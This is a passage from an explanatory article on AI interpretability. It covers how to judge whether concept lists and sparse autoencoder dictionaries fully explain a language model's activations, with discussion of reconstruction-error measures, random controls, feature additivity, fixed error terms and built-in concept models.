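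Šekrst and Geld accept such checks and propose a similar one for claims about a state's purpose. An analyst edits the claim and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the analyst can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

This reply works for claims that predict a specific change in behavior. It is weaker for a claim such as "the model believes it is being tested", because a state that only detects artificial-looking prompts could respond to steering in the same way. A successful check also doesn't show that the description includes everything that matters.

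### Controls

An analyst judging a completeness result needs to know how well a meaningless list of concepts would do. Suppose the activations have 512 coordinates but all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. Scores along ten randomly chosen directions will almost certainly determine the activation exactly, so those directions form a complete list. If ten named concepts are also complete, that is no evidence that the names are right.

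*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparisons of this kind, including random rotations of the activations. Rotating the activations while keeping the concept vectors fixed is equivalent to replacing the concept vectors with the same number of random directions that have the same angles between them. If an analyst repeats this 20 times and the real list does better than all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

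The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions it tested, some regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Many interpretability methods similarly find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. One demonstration in the paper used sentences from film reviews and an untrained version of the language model BERT. A simple classifier could still predict from the model's activations, to some extent, whether a review was positive.

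This is possible because even random weights pass on some information about the words. An analyst should therefore repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network of the same design and compare how much of the output variance is left unexplained in each network. The paper describes this as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may all do better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

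Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1, as Debot and Marra did, controls for leakage because a rounded score has no further digits to carry extra information. Sources disagree about whether this removes leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible in a model with rounded scores and independent training, and their leakage measures were close to zero for such models. But Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work by Mahinpei and colleagues in which rounded scores still leaked, though less.

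Rounded scores can still convey extra information through their errors. For example, if the pigmentation score is wrong mainly on photographs with dark corners, an error suggests that the photograph has dark corners. With 112 concepts and an average error rate of 4%, the errors could carry up to 27 bits, more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 bird species. The actual amount is probably far smaller under independent training, which doesn't reward encoding information in the errors.

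If accuracy drops after rounding, the scores may have been leaking, or rounding may have removed real differences of degree, such as the size of a bone spur. To find out which, the analyst can ask radiologists to grade the spurs on a finer scale and see whether those grades restore the lost accuracy.

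## What feature dictionaries leave out in language models

Nobody can list in advance every concept that a large language model might use, so many researchers learn features from the model's activations and then name each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. The rebuilt activation is never perfect, and the missing part may affect the model's output.

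### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation A by a matrix of learned weights and sets most of the results to zero. The results are the feature scores s₁, s₂, and so on.
2. The decoder multiplies each score by a learned direction dᵢ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector b.

The activation is then

A = b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + E

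where E is the reconstruction error. Training minimizes the average squared length of E while limiting the number of nonzero scores. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero.

A feature dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has coordinates. This can work because most features are rarely active. Suppose one coordinate holds the difference between two features that are never negative and seldom occur together. A positive value then almost always indicates the first feature, and a negative value the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

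The feature scores together may form a complete list of concepts. If the reconstruction error E were always zero, the scores would determine the activation, and the list would be complete for every response. Even when E is not zero, the list is complete if E does not affect the head's output or if the scores determine E. For example, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the reconstructions from one public collection of dictionaries were about 10% shorter than the activations. Multiplying the reconstructions by a constant would correct this part of the error, so the scores already contain the information needed to determine it.

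### Three measures of the error

The most common measure is the fraction of the activation's variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. The fraction explained, which is 1 minus this number, is the measure of success for natural language autoencoders.

Another measure uses the model's loss in predicting text. The analyst splices the reconstruction into the model in place of the activation and lets the remaining layers run. If L is the original loss, L_splice the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero the loss with the activation set to zero, then

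loss recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) / (L_zero − L)

The third measure is the share of attribution that passes through the error. The analyst estimates the effect of each term in the sum by taking its inner product with the gradient of the output, then divides the absolute value for E by the total of all the absolute values. In an analysis that covers several layers, a path from the input to the output can pass through features or an error term at each layer. If a fifth of the attribution passes through errors at each of five layers, independently, 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the paths avoid errors at every layer.

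Changing the worked example shows how far these measures can diverge. The output is still F = A₁ + A₂²/2, but A₃, which the head does not use, now has variance 1,000. The table compares two dictionaries, each of which reconstructs two coordinates exactly and sets the third to zero.

| Coordinates rebuilt | Variance unexplained | Squared error of the output after splicing | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
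| A₁ and A₂ | 99.8% | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ and A₃ | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first dictionary misses almost all of the activation, yet the output doesn't change. The second looks nearly perfect but leaves a third of the output's variance unexplained. Its splicing error is larger than its incompleteness because a better decoder would replace the missing A₂²/2 with its average of 1/2. At the activation (1, 2, 0), the second dictionary's error accounts for 2 of the output's 3 units, but gradient attribution estimates 4 for the error and 1 for A₁, which makes the error's share 80%.

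Loss recovered can also overstate a dictionary's quality, because setting an activation to zero often makes the model's predictions much worse. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats per word, the loss with zeros is 13.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.3. The dictionary recovers 97% of the loss, but the model gives the correct word about 26% less probability on a typical prediction. Loss recovered also compares the new predictions with the actual text rather than with the model's original predictions, so better predictions on some words can offset worse ones on others. Using the KL divergence from the model's original probabilities instead of the loss avoids both problems. This divergence is an upper bound on the incompleteness in bits, because the reconstruction followed by the head is one possible decoder of the scores.

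Attribution also depends on the method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two attribution methods to select the parts of language models that matter most for each of six tasks. The two methods' selections for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of the methods' selections for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The share of attribution through error terms could easily vary between methods too.

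### When one direction dominates the variance

The artificial A₃ has a close counterpart in real models. Some language models produce extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions in the text, and a single direction then accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained fraction U accordingly. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

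U = w · U_dominant + (1 − w) · U_rest

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance (w), and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost exactly. The dictionary therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance, even though it leaves 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

To see whether the other directions matter, Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on activations with the dominant direction removed, then added it back. This reduced the damage from splicing by up to 44% across the affected models. For Qwen, it also cut the error outside the dominant direction by about a third. That improvement hardly shows in the usual measure, which had only 0.04 percentage points left to gain.

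The severity of the problem varies between models. The dominant direction's share was 70% and 78% in two Gemma models. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position in each text, the share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen. Reporting the unexplained variance with and without the dominant direction would be an easy improvement.

An error's effect on the output also depends on its direction. Engels and colleagues describe a finding by Gurnee that reconstruction errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same length. Follow-up studies found that the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation to another. Models seem more sensitive to changes in these directions, so the length of an error predicts its effect poorly.

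### How predictable the error is

Earlier work had found that the reconstruction error shrinks as dictionaries grow but levels off above zero. In 2024, Engels and colleagues studied the error that remained, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A linear regression trained on 150,000 activations predicted the error vector from the activation. On another 97,000 activations, it explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. A similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Reconstructions that were too short accounted for only part of this predictability.

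High predictability more likely means that the dictionary is missing entire directions than that the predictable part of the error is harmless, because the regression uses the whole activation and not just the feature scores. In the worked example, a dictionary that omits A₂ has the error (0, A₂, 0), which a linear regression on the activation predicts perfectly even though the scores contain no information about A₂.

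Engels and colleagues called the part of a dictionary's error that isn't linearly predictable "nonlinear error". They compared dictionaries of very different sizes that all used about 60 features at a time. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so the improvement came from a reduction in the linearly predictable part. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat. If the middle-layer trend continues, adding features to the dictionary will never eliminate the error in those layers while only about 60 are used at a time. Larger dictionaries also tended to have high error on the same words as smaller ones.

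Other tests suggested that the two parts of the error differ slightly. New autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the nonlinear error and 54% when trained on the linear error. The features from the nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. A more thorough search for the best scores, with the dictionary's directions held fixed, reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

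The experiment most relevant to completeness added each of the two parts of the error back to the reconstruction and spliced the result into the model. Adding back either part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. This is good evidence that the head uses both parts, unlike A₃ in the worked example.

### Where the error comes from

Later work suggests that some of the error comes from using one dictionary to cover too many subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained only on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same model. The specialized dictionaries had smaller errors, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear. The general dictionaries had apparently left out linear structure that they could have represented with more features for medicine.

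Curved features may also cause a dictionary to miss rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider a feature whose values lie on a circle, which takes two numbers to describe. In their experiments, autoencoders covered the circle with many dictionary entries, each active on a short arc, and every extra entry reduced the loss slightly. If such a feature is common, training may keep adding entries for it instead of learning rare features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million entries represented only 3 million distinct features.

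Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models, since it depends on how common the features are and on their shape. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, extra features soon stopped helping. But if the problem occurs, average measures would probably miss it, because they give little weight to rare features.

The training objective can favor the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 study of sparsity settings, used artificial data with known features. When dictionaries had to use fewer features at a time than the data contained, one that mixed features together had a smaller reconstruction error than the correct one, so an analyst choosing by reconstruction error would discard the correct dictionary.

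*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder can reconstruct data fairly well while recovering almost none of the true features. On artificial data with 3,200 features, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, yet one of them recovered only three true features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in this simple setting, but the best type in another setting recovered only 43%.

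Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but researchers can check whether separate training runs find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the splicing results were already close to the reference. But for one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

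Delisle and Tan found that the features that look most important can be the least reproducible. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. Different runs had rebuilt the dominant direction from different sets of features, whose unwanted parts canceled each other out. Removing one feature left some of those parts uncanceled, which made that feature look important. A penalty on large scores raised the share of matched features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

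None of this rules out completeness, because different sets of features can span the same subspace. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that separate runs often find similar subspaces. Two dictionaries could then be equally complete but give an analyst different lists of feature names.

### Whether feature effects add up

The decoder adds features together to rebuild the activation, but the layers after it are usually nonlinear, so the features' separate effects may not add up. Readers of a feature list tend to assume that they do. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how well this assumption holds.

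For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one position, removed random subsets of them, and recorded a response such as the model's preference for one answer over another. They then fitted the best prediction that adds up a fixed effect for each feature. The additivity residual is the fraction of the response's variance across subsets that this prediction does not explain.

Suppose the response is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. If the four subsets of these features are equally likely, the response has a variance of 3/16. The best additive prediction is −1/4 plus 1/2 for each feature present, which is off by 1/4 for every subset. Its mean squared error is therefore 1/16, so the residual is 1/3 of the variance. Adding a term for the pair reduces the residual to zero.

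The residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task that Ma and colleagues tested, but it was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%. It rose to 12% when, as a control, they replaced the features with random rotations that spanned the same directions and had the same total. The learned features did better than the rotated ones in all 18 comparisons. This is good evidence that the learned directions are better units of explanation than arbitrary ones, even if they aren't unique.

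Feature effects were much less additive in steering, in which researchers add features to the activation to change the model's behavior. Ma and colleagues tested combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 exam questions. Summing the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained in new combinations. Including interactions between pairs of directions reduced this to 39%.

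A better reconstruction did not make joint effects easier to predict. Across six dictionaries for the same layer, the correlation between a prompt's unexplained variance and how often the additive prediction got the direction of an effect wrong was between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks. The correlation between the additivity residual and this error rate was between 0.27 and 0.43.

Even perfect additivity would not show that a list is complete. In the worked example, the effects of A₁ and A₃ add up exactly, but a list of only those two leaves out A₂.

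### Error terms held fixed

In these experiments, Ma and colleagues kept the reconstruction error at its original value while they removed features. This is a common practice. The analyst computes E once, on the original input, and adds it back after every change to the scores:

A_new = b + s₁′d₁ + s₂′d₂ + … + E

If the scores don't change, A_new equals A and the model behaves exactly as before. Any difference after changing the scores is therefore due to the features and not to a poor reconstruction. This method makes sense for measuring the features' effects, which was Ma and colleagues' aim.

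Adding a dictionary's reconstruction error back to its output makes the model's behavior match the unchanged model perfectly. This match is misleading as evidence of completeness, because any dictionary would produce it. A dictionary with no features outputs only its bias b, so its error is A − b. Adding that error back still restores the activation A.

An incomplete dictionary can also pass tests in which its features change. Suppose the dictionary in the worked example contains only A₁, and the activation is (1, 2, 0). The fixed error is then (0, 2, 0). Raising A₁ from 1 to 2 raises the output from 3 to 4, as the feature's meaning predicts. Every experiment of this kind will succeed because the error term supplies the missing A₂, even though the dictionary leaves a third of the output's variance unexplained.

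To test completeness, the analyst has to keep the scores and swap in the error from another input with similar scores, as in the earlier tests that replaced the remainder. In the worked example, this exposes the missing A₂. With a real autoencoder, encoding the combined activation may give different scores, so the analyst should run the encoder again and discard combinations whose scores have changed noticeably.

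Holding errors fixed can also hide effects when an analysis covers several layers. Suppose raising an early feature by one unit raises the output by 1.0 through features in a later layer, and by another 0.5 through that layer's error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An analyst who holds that error fixed measures an effect of 1.0 instead of the actual 1.5.

One way to reduce the problem is to explain the error using features from earlier parts of the model. Engels and colleagues tried this at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, but those features accounted for at most about 10% of the total error.

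### Language models with built-in concepts

Another approach is to build the concepts into the language model during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before the final layer, it splits the activation into three parts:

A = K + U + ε

K is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 known concepts, which an automated system labeled in the training text. U is a similar sum for a larger set of unknown concepts, which the model learns during training. The residual ε is whatever is left. The final layer is linear, so each possible word's logit is exactly the sum of contributions from K, U and ε.

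To discourage the model from relying on the residual, training randomly drops it and teaches U to match whatever K leaves out. Madsen and colleagues then measure how much of the prediction comes from concepts. If k, u and r are the contributions of the three parts to a word's logit, the concept contribution is

(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |r|)

averaged over predictions. For Steerling-8B it was 0.876, somewhat below the 0.915 that they had extrapolated from smaller models. On standard benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average for open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

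A high concept contribution can be misleading when contributions cancel. If known concepts contribute k = 5, unknown concepts contribute u = −5 and the residual contributes r = 1, the measure is 10/11, or 91%, even though the logit of 1 equals the residual's contribution. The measure also counts known and unknown concepts together, so a model whose known concepts contributed nothing could still score 100%.

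Removing the residual would ensure that every contribution to the model's predictions comes from the concepts. But those predictions would get worse if the residual carries useful information that the concepts lack.

Even without a residual, the known concepts may be far from complete, because training pushes U to absorb whatever they miss. Their names are also imperfect. Another language model rated how well each name matches the words its concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The known concepts' scores may also leak extra information, though training reduces this by sometimes replacing them with the true labels. To test whether the known concepts are enough, an analyst would have to keep K and replace both U and ε with values from other inputs.
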